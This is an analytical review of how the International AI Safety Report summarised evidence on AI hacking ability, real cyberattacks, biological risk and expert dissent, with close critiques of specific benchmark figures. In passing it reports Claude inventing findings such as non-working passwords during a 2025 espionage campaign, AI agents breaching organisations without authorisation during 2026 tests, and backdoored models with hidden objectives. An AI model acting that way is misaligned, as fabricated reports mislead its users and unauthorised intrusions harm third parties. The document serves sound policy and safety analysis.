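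According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This may treat mixed evidence more honestly, but it makes ratings from before and after the change hard to compare. Critics had already complained about changing standards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* says that in 2023 the company promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and argues that the company released Opus 4 without a public definition in its policy. The system card for Opus 4 does describe the kind of danger ASL-4 would cover, but Anthropic called that work preliminary. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

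Google DeepMind's cyber ratings have changed less. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert thresholds for both cybersecurity and CBRN, though the October 2025 Key Update mentions only CBRN. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record, describes the later Gemini 3.1 Pro as past the cyber alert threshold but short of the critical level.

These ratings do not share a common scale, because OpenAI's High, Anthropic's ASL-3 and Google DeepMind's critical level refer to different users, harms and comparison points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, among the work researchers need to do. Until researchers agree on such thresholds, a count of companies that "could not rule out" a danger combines judgements made against different standards.

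## Tests of hacking ability

Researchers can test hacking much more directly than work on weapons. They build a harmless copy of a target, let an AI attack it and check automatically whether the attack succeeded. This gives the Report's cyber sections exact success rates from tests that are easy to repeat. What a rate means depends on how much help the testers gave the AI and what they counted as success.

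### Three kinds of test

The Report draws on three kinds of test, and each leaves out a large part of a real attack.

| Test | What the AI has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in supplied source code | Read a program's code and produce an input that makes the program fail | Choosing a target, working without its code, turning a failure into control of a computer, avoiding detection |
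| Capture-the-flag challenges | Break into a prepared system or solve a security puzzle, and retrieve a hidden piece of text | Doubt about whether a way in exists, movement through a whole organisation, people defending the system |
| Simulated network attacks | Move through several connected computers to a final goal | The disorder of a real organisation, the cost of being caught and, often, live defenders |

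Source code is the text that programmers write to make a program. Anyone can read the code of open-source software, but an attacker usually cannot see the code that a bank or a hospital runs internally. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 edition that results from tests where the source code is visible do not reliably transfer to attacks on hidden code.

An AI attempting a capture-the-flag challenge can assume that a solution exists, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), whose *Cybench* benchmark contains 40 such challenges, point out that each one typically tests a single skill, while real attacks may link several weaknesses. They still consider well-chosen challenges an effective proxy for real hacking.

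Tests on simulated networks come closest to a real attack, because the AI has to find its own route and recover from mistakes. *PACEbench* (2025) describes a benchmark that adds these difficulties in stages. AI models did worse as the flaws became harder to exploit and the environment more complex, and none could defeat standard security defences.

### 79% against 21%

Figure 2.2, the main chart in the 2025 edition's cyber section, shows that AI models' scores rose during 2024. According to the caption, OpenAI's o1 autonomously detected 79% of vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

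These scores come from a separate experiment that used material from the competition. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024) tested models on one program from the semifinal, a modified version of the web server Nginx in which the organisers had planted flaws. o1-preview, the early version of o1, triggered 11 of the 14 flaws, and GPT-4o triggered three. The paper's abstract gives o1-preview's score as 64.71%, which is 11 out of 17, although the released program contained only 14 flaws. The Report's figure of 79% is based on the correct total of 14.

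"Autonomously detecting" describes the task poorly. For each flaw, the researchers gave the model the files that contained it and named the type of error the flaw should cause. They first repaired every other flaw in the program so that these would not distract the model. The model then had up to eight attempts to write an input that caused the error, with automatic feedback after each failure. It did not have to search the whole program, which is much of the work of finding a vulnerability. But it did have to prove that the flaw was real by triggering it, which is harder than pointing to a suspicious line.

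The chart also makes the improvement look more general than it was. It includes only the best new model for each month, so it leaves out o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview and that triggered two flaws. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro triggered three, as did the older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the newer version triggered two. One model had made a large advance, but five others, including GPT-4o, scored between 14% and 21%.

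### From 10% to 17.5%

The same caption gives "vulnerability detection rates" on Cybench of 10% for Claude 3 Opus and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are the percentage of challenges each model fully solved, and the challenges include cryptography and forensics as well as finding flaws. Cybench has 40 challenges, so Opus solved four and Sonnet solved seven.

A difference of three challenges is small, especially as each model had only one attempt at each challenge. When Zhang, Perry and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts and counted the best, its score rose from 12.5% to 17.5% without any change to the model. o1-preview solved only 10% of the challenges, no more than Claude 3 Opus, although it was far ahead of every other model on the Nginx flaws. The caption does not mention o1-preview's Cybench score. Officials who saw only one of the two scores would conclude either that o1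 had transformed AI hacking (from the 79%) or that nothing had changed (from Cybench).

In the body text, Bengio fairly reports that models without guidance could not solve challenges that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Zhang, Perry and colleagues measured difficulty by "first solve time", the time the first human team needed in the original competition, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. At least one AI model solved 73% of the challenges with times of up to 11 minutes, and none solved any with longer times. Extra attempts, web search and better access to the computer's command line did not raise this limit.

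The 11-minute limit applies to models working without guidance. The researchers also tested them with guidance, breaking each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contained the weakness, and asking these in order. With that help, GPT-4o solved a challenge that had taken the first human team 52 minutes. In a later experiment with three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours. A person who already knows roughly what to look for could therefore get much more from these models than the 11-minute limit implies.

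The same paragraph of the 2025 edition also reports that some models, and pairs of models advising each other, performed about as well as people given about 35 minutes per task. This figure and the 11-minute limit come from different tests and different human comparisons, so they do not contradict each other, but they could easily seem to if either were quoted without its source.

### How the results became "low- and medium-complexity"

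The executive summary and the opening box of the cyber section condense these results into the statement that AI has shown capabilities in "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks". This phrase describes how hard the tasks were but, unlike "low to moderate success" in the body text, not how often the AI succeeded.

The phrase loosely fits the 11-minute limit, which is near the bottom of a range that extends to almost 25 hours. Even if every doubling of time counts as an equal step in difficulty, 11 minutes is only about a quarter of the way up, so "low" would have been closer than "medium". The phrase is also compatible with the 17.5% score, but readers would not guess from it that the best model failed more than four-fifths of the challenges.

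It does not fit the Nginx result. The competition's organisers rated the difficulty of nine of the 14 flaws, and Ristea and colleagues list those ratings alongside each model's successes.

| Organisers' rating | Flaws | Triggered by o1-preview | Triggered by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| No rating | 5 | 4 | 1 |

o1-preview triggered every flaw that the organisers considered hard and missed one that they considered easy. Perhaps a flaw that is hard to find becomes easy once someone supplies the right file, in which case the ratings do not measure the difficulty of this task. Either way, "low- and medium-complexity" does not describe the result. A more accurate summary would have been that AI could often exploit flaws in code when told where to look, but rarely solved professional hacking challenges unaided.

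### Why a score can be too high and too low

The 2025 edition warns that test scores can both overstate and understate the danger. Scores can be too high because testers often take challenges and code from public websites, so a model may have seen the material, or published solutions, during training. Zhang, Perry and colleagues cite an example from another set of challenges. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Tests can also overstate ability by simplifying the target.

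Scores can understate the danger if testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. On Cybench, the software that connected each model to the computer allowed 15 steps per unguided challenge and kept only the last three in the model's memory. A fuller command-line interface improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results but worsened GPT-4o's, so a tester who tries only one setup may miss the best one. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue that some earlier evaluations "dramatically underestimated" AI models because of weak elicitation. They suggest paying outside teams to compete to get the best performance from the models.

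Most scores also give no credit for nearly complete attempts that a human partner could finish. On Cybench, o1-preview solved 10% of the challenges but correctly answered 46.8% of the smaller questions they were broken into, the highest share of any model.

Training on the test material is unlikely to explain the 79% score, because the organisers had only recently released the modified program. The simplified task matters much more, since the researchers gave o1-preview the right files and named the expected error. The test did not measure how far the score would have fallen if the model had searched the whole program without those hints.

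Two of the model's three failures suggest that the score was also too low in one respect. On one flaw, the model began refusing to help, apparently in response to its own earlier output, and each refusal used up an attempt. On another, it identified the vulnerable feature but got a detail of the input wrong. If the model had cooperated on the first and a human had corrected the input on the second, the score would have been 13 out of 14, or 93%.

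These corrections do not cancel out, because they apply to different threats. Someone worried about a skilled attacker using AI as an assistant should adjust the score upwards, while someone worried about an AI attacking software by itself should adjust it downwards, possibly by a lot. The sample is also small. A standard calculation from 11 successes in 14 gives a 95% range of about 49% to 95% for the success rate, even for similar flaws under the same conditions. An official could safely write that "o1-preview triggered 11 of 14 planted flaws in one program when given the relevant code".

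### How 77% lost the word "synthetic"

Stronger results were available by October 2025. In the first Key Update, Bengio reports that one AI system in DARPA's competition identified 77% of "synthetic software vulnerabilities" and patched 61%. He gives a balanced account, writing that AI can compete with top human teams in hacking competitions but has significant weaknesses in carrying out full attacks without human guidance.

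The 77% figure became less precise in the 2026 edition:

| Place | What the AI identified |
|---|---|
| October 2025 Key Update | 77% of "synthetic software vulnerabilities" |
| 2026 body text | 77% of those "introduced by the competition organisers" |
| 2026 opening box | 77% of "vulnerabilities in real software" |
| 2026 executive summary | 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software" |

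The programs were real, but the organisers had written most of the flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition's final in August 2025, explains that they did this to avoid using flaws that AI models might have seen in training. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains, so nobody can calculate what percentage of them an AI has found, which is what the executive summary describes.

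The final was still a much more realistic test than the Nginx experiment. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for around 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of credit for language models. In some tasks the systems had to search an entire program, and in others they examined a recent change to it. These changes ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines and contained 30 of the 63 planted flaws. The systems also relied heavily on fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Two teams used only fuzzing to prove that flaws existed, with language models in supporting roles. Bengio and colleagues mention "conventional security tools" in the 2026 body text but not in the box or the executive summary, so readers of those summaries may credit the language models with all the success.

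The 77% figure is hard to trace because no whole number of successes out of 63 rounds to it, since 48 gives 76% and 49 gives 78%. The Report must therefore use a different total from the one Zhang, Park and colleagues use. Its figure may also combine the discoveries of all seven teams, which would make it higher than any single system's score. Until somebody names the system that found 77%, officials should not attribute the result to "an AI agent".

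The Key Update adds that the system worked "across 54 million lines of code". The 24 programs in the scored round total fewer than 10 million lines, according to the sizes that Zhang, Park and colleagues list. The larger number presumably includes several versions of the same programs.

### The top 5% came from another competition

The 2026 box makes a more serious error when it states that finding 77% of the vulnerabilities placed the AI agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". DARPA's final had seven teams, all of which entered AI systems, and only 42 teams reached the semifinal.

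The ranking almost certainly comes from AI vs. Humans, a capture-the-flag competition with about 400 teams. Petrov and Volkov reported in May 2025, three months before DARPA's final, that AI teams had ranked in the top 5% there. Bengio and colleagues apparently merged the results of two competitions with different tasks and opponents. The body of the cyber section mentions the 77% but not the ranking, and the box has no reference numbers, so readers can't easily find the mistake. The executive summary omits the ranking, so it doesn't contain the mistake.

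The top 5% figure depends on how many teams are counted. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), in which developers report their own agent's results, lists AI vs. Humans as having 163 teams. The agent solved 19 of the 20 challenges and finished 21st, which is about the top 5% of 400 teams but the top 13% of 163. The smaller number may exclude teams that registered but did not take part.

Rankings also depend on when they are recorded. In Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger competition, the same agent worked fast enough to rank 22nd out of 8,129 teams after three hours. Its developers then stopped it, and it finished 859th, mainly because human teams continued to solve challenges after it had stopped.

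Other results in the 2026 edition show how much the choice of competition matters. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that came in the top 3% of picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. They do not discuss a stronger result from November 2025. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 came 25th in one of that year's hardest events, one place behind the world's third-ranked team and one place ahead of the seventh-ranked team.

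The 2026 edition also replaces Figure 2.2 with a chart of four benchmarks, including Cybench and an updated version of the Nginx test. None of them tests a whole attack, and one tests malware analysis, a skill useful mainly to defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the Nginx test, was also a writer for the interim and 2026 editions of the Report, and Percy Liang, a co-author of Cybench, was a Senior Adviser for the interim report. The Report's asterisks do not mark these overlaps, which are hard to avoid in a small field.

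### Apprentice-level tasks

The claim that AI completes apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time is also widely repeated, but it does not appear in the October 2025 Key Update, the 2026 executive summary or the 2026 section on cyberattacks. The Key Update does report a 50% success rate, but for some coding tasks that would take a person more than two hours.

The practical risk from a 50% success rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how many tasks the attack requires. If an attacker can try a task three times and each attempt has an independent 50% chance, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time. If an attack requires five such tasks in a row with only one attempt at each, it will succeed about 3% of the time. The figure is more worrying for single tasks that an attacker can easily repeat than for long attacks in which a mistake might alert the defenders.

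### How long the descriptions lasted

In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that AI models "still cannot beat human experts" at hacking. Four months after that edition came out, Petrov and Volkov published contrary evidence from competitions open to teams of all abilities. Most of the losing teams may not have been experts, so whether this evidence disproved the claim depends on who counts as an expert. In November 2025, just over nine months after the edition's publication, Reworr and colleagues provided much stronger evidence when they reported GPT-5's result against elite teams.

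Competitions may stop being useful for measuring further progress. *Cybersecurity AI* describes an agent that captured 41 of 45 flags and won a competition with 155 teams. Its developers argue that contests made of separate puzzles are now "a solved game" for well-designed agents, and recommend contests in which teams attack and defend live systems. They have an interest in presenting their agent as a turning point, but a test on which the best systems score over 90% leaves little room to show improvement.

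The most important limit reported in the 2026 edition is that AI systems could not yet carry out whole cyberattacks autonomously, partly because they lost track of earlier steps and did not recover from simple errors. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so this description was already two months old when it came out in February 2026. After OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, officials could no longer safely treat the description as current, even though a company's rating is not a test result.

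A limit of this kind can disappear quickly. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. If an AI completed each step 95% of the time and a single failure ended the attempt, it would finish the whole attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time, although a test of single steps would show a rise of only four percentage points. These rates are illustrative, and an AI that could recover from its mistakes would do better.

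## Evidence from real cyberattacks

Tests on prepared systems can't show whether criminals and spies use AI in real attacks. For evidence of this, the Report relies mainly on threat intelligence, which consists of companies' reports on attackers they have observed. AI developers and security firms write most of these reports, and each company sees only part of an attack.

### What each company can see

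An AI developer can see when a user asks its models for help with malicious software, but often can't tell whether the user went on to attack anyone. It also learns nothing about people who use a rival's product. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, where no company can monitor them. The published cases therefore involve attackers who used a monitored service and got caught, and more careful groups may behave differently.

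A security firm can examine the damage on a customer's computer, but it has to guess whether AI helped cause it. The 2026 edition's table of cyber threats quotes the security firm CrowdStrike on a destructive program that a language model had "likely" written. It also quotes Microsoft, which reported that attacks on people's accounts and identities rose 32% in the first half of 2025 and wrote that this "may reflect" greater use of AI.

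Neither kind of company can see who is carrying out an attack. Analysts infer the attacker's identity from clues such as the choice of targets, the hours of activity and overlap with a known group's tools, but one group can imitate another. Companies rarely publish the raw records, which may contain private data or teach attackers how to avoid detection, so outsiders usually cannot check the analysts' conclusions.

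Trends are weaker evidence than individual cases. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cites a sample of email accounts in which "novel social engineering attacks" (new ways of deceiving people) rose by 135% between January and February 2023. Bengio writes that this rise is thought to correspond to the spread of ChatGPT. The timing fits but does not show that the senders used ChatGPT. By 2026 the writers were more cautious, noting that better detection could also cause a rise in recorded attacks.

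### From "exploring" to "actively use"

In its section on hacking, the interim report draws on research to discuss what AI could do for attackers, and describes no real group using it. The 2025 report says in the section's opening box that state-sponsored groups were "actively exploring" AI to survey their targets. In the corresponding box, the 2026 report finds "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers "actively use" AI.

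"Exploring" understated what the writers already knew in 2025, so the change in attackers' behaviour was probably smaller than it looks. In the body of that edition, Bengio writes that state-sponsored groups had "reportedly used" AI to translate technical papers, study publicly known software flaws, research satellite communications, write scripts and make malicious software harder to detect. These examples closely match ones that OpenAI and Microsoft published in February 2024 about groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The groups used AI mostly as an assistant for research and programming.

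The stronger verb appeared in October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that AI companies reported state-linked and criminal groups "actively using" AI models. They cited one report each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from that year. The tasks they listed were translation, analysis of known flaws, avoiding detection and writing code for hacking tools, much the same as in the 2025 edition. The main additions were criminals and more companies reporting the same thing. The Key Update came out a month before Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign, so that case can't explain the change of verb.

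Bengio and colleagues introduce this evidence by claiming that performance in tests "is translating into real-world impacts". The tasks they list show that attackers use AI, but not that AI makes their attacks more damaging.

The 2026 edition relies on the same three reports and an earlier one by OpenAI for its statement about groups linked to states. All four have the Report's asterisk for industry sources. "Strong evidence" is still a fair description of the claim that attackers use AI, because three competing companies each found such users in their own records. The evidence that AI has made attacks worse is much thinner. The table of threats gives these assessments:

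| Activity | Trend, 2024 to 2025 | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | "very likely" |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | "likely" |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase | Apparently limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
| Developing attacks | Increase | Apparently some, but probably secondary to other factors |

The two confident ratings are for phishing and similar deception, which, according to the caption, are outside the section's scope and appear only for comparison. For breaking into computers and stealing data, the section's subject, the Report judges that other factors probably mattered more. Quoting "very likely" as the Report's view of AI's part in cyberattacks would therefore be a mistake, because that rating applies to deception. However, the Report adds that some of the people stealing data would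 have been unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. If that is right, AI may matter more to a few unskilled attackers than the overall trend suggests.

The 2026 box and body also differ on scale. According to the box, it "remains uncertain" whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, but according to the body, AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale", and only its exact effect on how often attacks happen is unknown. The box's wording fits the evidence better, because the International AI Safety Report acknowledges in the same section that its sources rarely allow AI's effect to be separated from other causes.

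### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most detailed case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts it found and notified the authorities.

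Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from surveying a network to breaking into it and the choice of which data to keep. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

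Anthropic based the percentage on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but did not define the unit of work. In one of its two examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People accounted for between 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples, so the human share of 10–20% must either measure something other than time or include other tasks. The attackers also had to build the software that directed Claude, and it is unclear whether the estimate covers that labour.

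Descriptions of the 80–90% figure changed as it spread. The full report mostly applies it to tactical work, the post applies it to "the campaign", and the 2026 edition applies it to "the effort involved in an intrusion". "Tactical" was a useful qualifier, because a count of small tasks would understate the contribution of the people who chose the targets, built the system and decided what to steal.

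The post also originally overstated the AI's speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, so it still supports the claim of automation. But it shows only that software was sending the requests, not how much judgement the AI exercised. Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

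Outside experts questioned how much the case proved. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), an Ars Technica article, the security researcher Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Others compared the system to decades-old automated hacking tools, which have been useful but haven't transformed what attackers can do. The article also pointed to the low success rate, since automation is less useful to a spy if most of the break-ins fail.

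Another common complaint was that Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could use to look for the same intruders. The full report contains none, and it doesn't name any victims or explain why Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, although Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in that conclusion in the post.

These objections cast more doubt on the campaign's importance than on whether it happened. Anthropic had records of how the group used its product, and it had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing misuse of Claude. It did have a commercial reason to stress Claude's capabilities, since it ended the report by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence. It also wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced AI models, while acknowledging that it could see only how people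 used Claude. The claim about other models is a reasonable guess, but the campaign provides no evidence for it.

In the body of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues attribute the 80–90% figure to "one AI developer" and mention that people made the critical decisions. In the box, they drop the attribution and state as fact that at least one real incident involved "semi-autonomous" capabilities. That term is more cautious and more accurate than Anthropic's description. But neither passage mentions that only a handful of about 30 attempts succeeded, or that the AI invented results.

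Anthropic has since published more cases. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists one group for the November 2025 report and 37 labels for Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. These counts do not show a 37-fold rise in AI-run attacks, because the later report covers misuse in general rather than a single campaign.

From July 2026, companies also disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems without authorisation during tests (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026; Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). No criminal was directing these agents, so the incidents are not evidence of misuse. However, officials can no longer treat the 2025 statement that published systems had not "autonomously executed real-world intrusions", or the "cannot yet"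 in the 2026 box, as current.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

AI that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or help the program's owner fix it. Every edition of the report addresses which side gains more, and the answer in the summaries has hardly changed.

| Edition | Summary or opening box | Body text |
|---|---|---|
| Interim 2024 | "no substantial evidence yet" of automation that could tip the balance towards attackers | AI will help defenders too, but slow repairs leave attackers openings |
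| 2025 | The ultimate effect "remains unclear" | Attackers are likely to gain "only under specific conditions" |
| October 2025 Key Update | Which side will benefit more is a "critical research question" | "currently unclear", with one argument for each side |
| 2026 | "remains uncertain" | Depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards |

The 2024 statement is narrower than the later ones. It concerns evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks and does not address whether attackers or defenders were ahead, so an official could not fairly cite it as a finding that the balance between them was stable.

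The summary and body of the 2025 report are consistent but leave different impressions. In the body, Bengio describes a problem that could favour attackers for some time, besides the two conditions (AI automating attack but not defence, or attackers having better AI than some defenders). Organisations depend on a great deal of old code that nobody has checked with advanced AI, and they repair flaws slowly because they have to test each change. He gives the example of Heartbleed, which continued to expose systems for weeks after a repair was available. He warns of a "critical transition period" in which attackers could use AI to find such flaws faster than defenders fix them.

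The box mentions that small organisations and critical services may be unable to adopt AI defences, but not that this would favour attackers. "Remains unclear" is accurate about the long run, but a reader could think the writers had no view on the next few years. A better summary would say that attackers may gain at first wherever defenders adopt AI slowly, and that the eventual effect is unclear.

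The Key Update gives one argument that favours attackers and one that favours defenders. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice. In a hypothetical attack with six steps, if the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 26% of the time. If AI helps the attacker hide and the chance of detection falls to 10% per step, that figure rises to about 53%. If AI helps the defender instead and the chance of detection rises to 30%, it falls to about 12%. The example shows why a small advantage for either side could matter a great deal, and why it is hard to predict the outcome from tests of single skills.

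Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), one of the two sources that Bengio and colleagues cite for "currently unclear", explicitly does not try to settle whether AI will favour attack or defence. It is fair to cite it for uncertainty, but it is not evidence that anyone has measured the balance and found it even.

The same Key Update includes a much firmer forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre expects that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly" make attacks more effective and efficient, a phrase it defines as 95–100% confidence. The Report rarely uses such calibrated language, and here it takes it from the Centre. The balance between attackers and defenders could still be uncertain, because defences could improve just as much as attacks. An official who quoted only the 95–100% figure could easily give the impression that attackers were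 almost certain to gain the advantage.

The 2026 edition no longer presents the two points as conditions. It does describe a version of the second, explaining that critical sectors can't easily adopt AI security tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers face no such constraint. It also mentions developments that could help defenders, such as AI agents that find and repair flaws, and AI tools that rewrite old code. Both the body and the executive summary describe the outcome as uncertain, but only the body gives officials something to act on, such as standards for security tools.

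### Why biology has no similar record

No comparable series of reports exists for biological misuse. Cyberattacks are common, and they leave traces on computers that victims pay security firms to examine. AI can also carry out part of a cyberattack, and the developer may then have a record of it. Biological attacks are rare, and most of the work happens in laboratories, where AI companies can't see it. A developer may notice a suspicious question about a virus, but a student or a vaccine researcher could ask the same question, and the conversation would not show whether anyone tried to act on the answer. Governments may know of cases that they keep secret.

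The lack of known attacks is therefore only slightly reassuring. Three years without an AI-assisted biological attack would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an underlying rate of up to about one a year. Even a far lower rate would be alarming for an event that could kill many people. Three years without attacks would be much stronger evidence against a type of cyberattack that criminals would otherwise have attempted thousands of times.

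The Report's wording reflects this difference. Bengio and colleagues write in 2026 that attackers "are actively using" AI for hacking, but that developers "could not exclude the possibility" of AI helping novices to make biological weapons. This wording supports only the conclusion that people have observed cyber misuse and not biological misuse. Officials may wrongly conclude from it that the cyber risk is real and the biological risk hypothetical, or that the cyber risk is greater. The wording does not compare how much harm each could do, and a rare biological attack could be far worse than many ordinary cyberattacks.

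The 2026 executive summary lists both biological and cyber misuse under the heading "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing", although its entry on biology describes only what AI systems can provide and what developers could not rule out. The heading is defensible because it refers to "several" risks rather than all of them. But an official who skimmed the page could easily conclude, mistakenly, that investigators had begun to find AI-assisted biological attacks, as they have found AI-assisted cyberattacks.

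## How expert disagreement and secret evidence were recorded

The Report's contributors drew different conclusions from the same thin evidence on biology and hacking. On biology, they also knew that governments and companies held evidence that contributors could not see. The Report acknowledges both problems, but often in wording too general to help an official with a particular risk.

### Four ways to describe a split

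The International AI Safety Report usually gives the range of expert opinion without saying how many experts hold each view. In the 2026 section on biology, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts think equipment, materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. They also write that some experts argue AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. They cite three sources for the first view and one for the second, but those numbers do not show how many experts hold either. The two views are also compatible, since AI could make the work somewhat easier and still leave it too hard for a novice.

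The 2026 section on cyberattacks has another example, in a box about attacks on AI systems themselves. Some researchers expect that attackers will be able to tamper with a model during its development and give it a hidden objective that is hard to detect. Others expect security measures to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues cite source 514 for both views and one further source for the first, so the apparent division among researchers may be one paper's account of a debate.

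A survey could measure how many experts hold each view. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, but neither the biology section nor the cyber section contains a survey of experts. A survey would be imperfect, because the answers would depend on whom the organisers invited, and few people know both virology and AI well. It would at least show whether "some experts" means a few people or half the field.

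Another method is to explain why experts disagree. In the highlights of the interim report, Bengio attributes different views on hacking, biological attacks and other risks to different expectations about what steps society will take to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast AI will improve. For example, two specialists might accept the same test results but disagree about the danger because only one of them expects governments to tighten laboratory security. This explanation is more useful to ministers than a bare statement that opinions differ, because it shows that the experts disagree partly about what governments will do.

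An explanation can also reduce a broad dispute to one question. Knott's university seminar slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, identified the main disagreement about future AI capabilities as how far "further scaling" (using more data and computing power) would overcome current weaknesses. The 2026 biology section raises a similarly narrow question about whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or enables people with little knowledge. The answer would affect whom a government should watch, but the section does not explain why researchers disagree.

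Experts who disagree about a danger can still agree on what evidence is missing. The cyber section of the International AI Safety Report 2025 calls for tests of complete attacks, measurements of how long people take to do the same tasks, and studies of human attackers working with AI. The biology section notes that no test of novices in the laboratory had been published. Hong and colleagues published one 13 months later, but the disagreement continued. Lists of missing evidence help officials decide which research to fund, but they do not specify which results would change experts' views.

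### The Irish dissent of 2024

The interim report also printed a named dissent, on a page headed "Differing views". The Chair and the secretariat tried to reach consensus within the Expert Advisory Panel and sent its members a near-final draft. Any member who still disagreed could ask them to note the disagreement. The page names only one of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder.

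Seoighe thought the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but feared its language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken its influence on policymakers. He asked future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to discuss regulation alongside technical remedies. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments carried out before developers build and release AI systems, and called their absence a significant omission.

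None of this concerns a particular claim about biology or hacking. The complaint about tone fits the biology section poorly, because its opening box stated that AI systems did not present a clear current threat. It fits the conclusion better, where Bengio lists AI-enabled terrorism, large-scale unemployment and loss of control over AI among the worst possible outcomes.

The other 31 members recorded no disagreement, but some may have had objections that they thought too small to print or preferred not to raise in public. The procedure also applied only to the panel, so a writer or Senior Adviser who disagreed with the section on hacking, for example, could not record it on this page.

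The Chair, Bengio, does not mention Seoighe's dissent in his note, which appears on the two pages before it. The closest he comes to a reply is his remark that discussing capabilities and risks "in a balanced way" had been especially important to him. He blames the short schedule for gaps in coverage and promises more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, but does not mention human rights assessments.

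He wanted the next report to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling the research was, given its methodology. This was a fair criticism of the biology box, which called the available studies limited without explaining that they were too small to detect a modest effect.

Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" page in its contents. Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee in 2025, and that year's edition came somewhat closer to his view on tone. In it, Bengio writes that AI helps people and organisations in most applications, and he warns in the key findings that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism". Seoighe may or may not have prompted these changes. The 2026 edition moved away from his request on human rights by leaving such broader effects to other assessments, including the UN scientific panel's.

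The introduction to the 2026 edition states only that contributors "differ on some points". A named objection would have shown who disagreed and about what. The United States commented on drafts but stayed out of the final version, which had no page where the country could have explained why.

### "Decades away" or "within the next few years"

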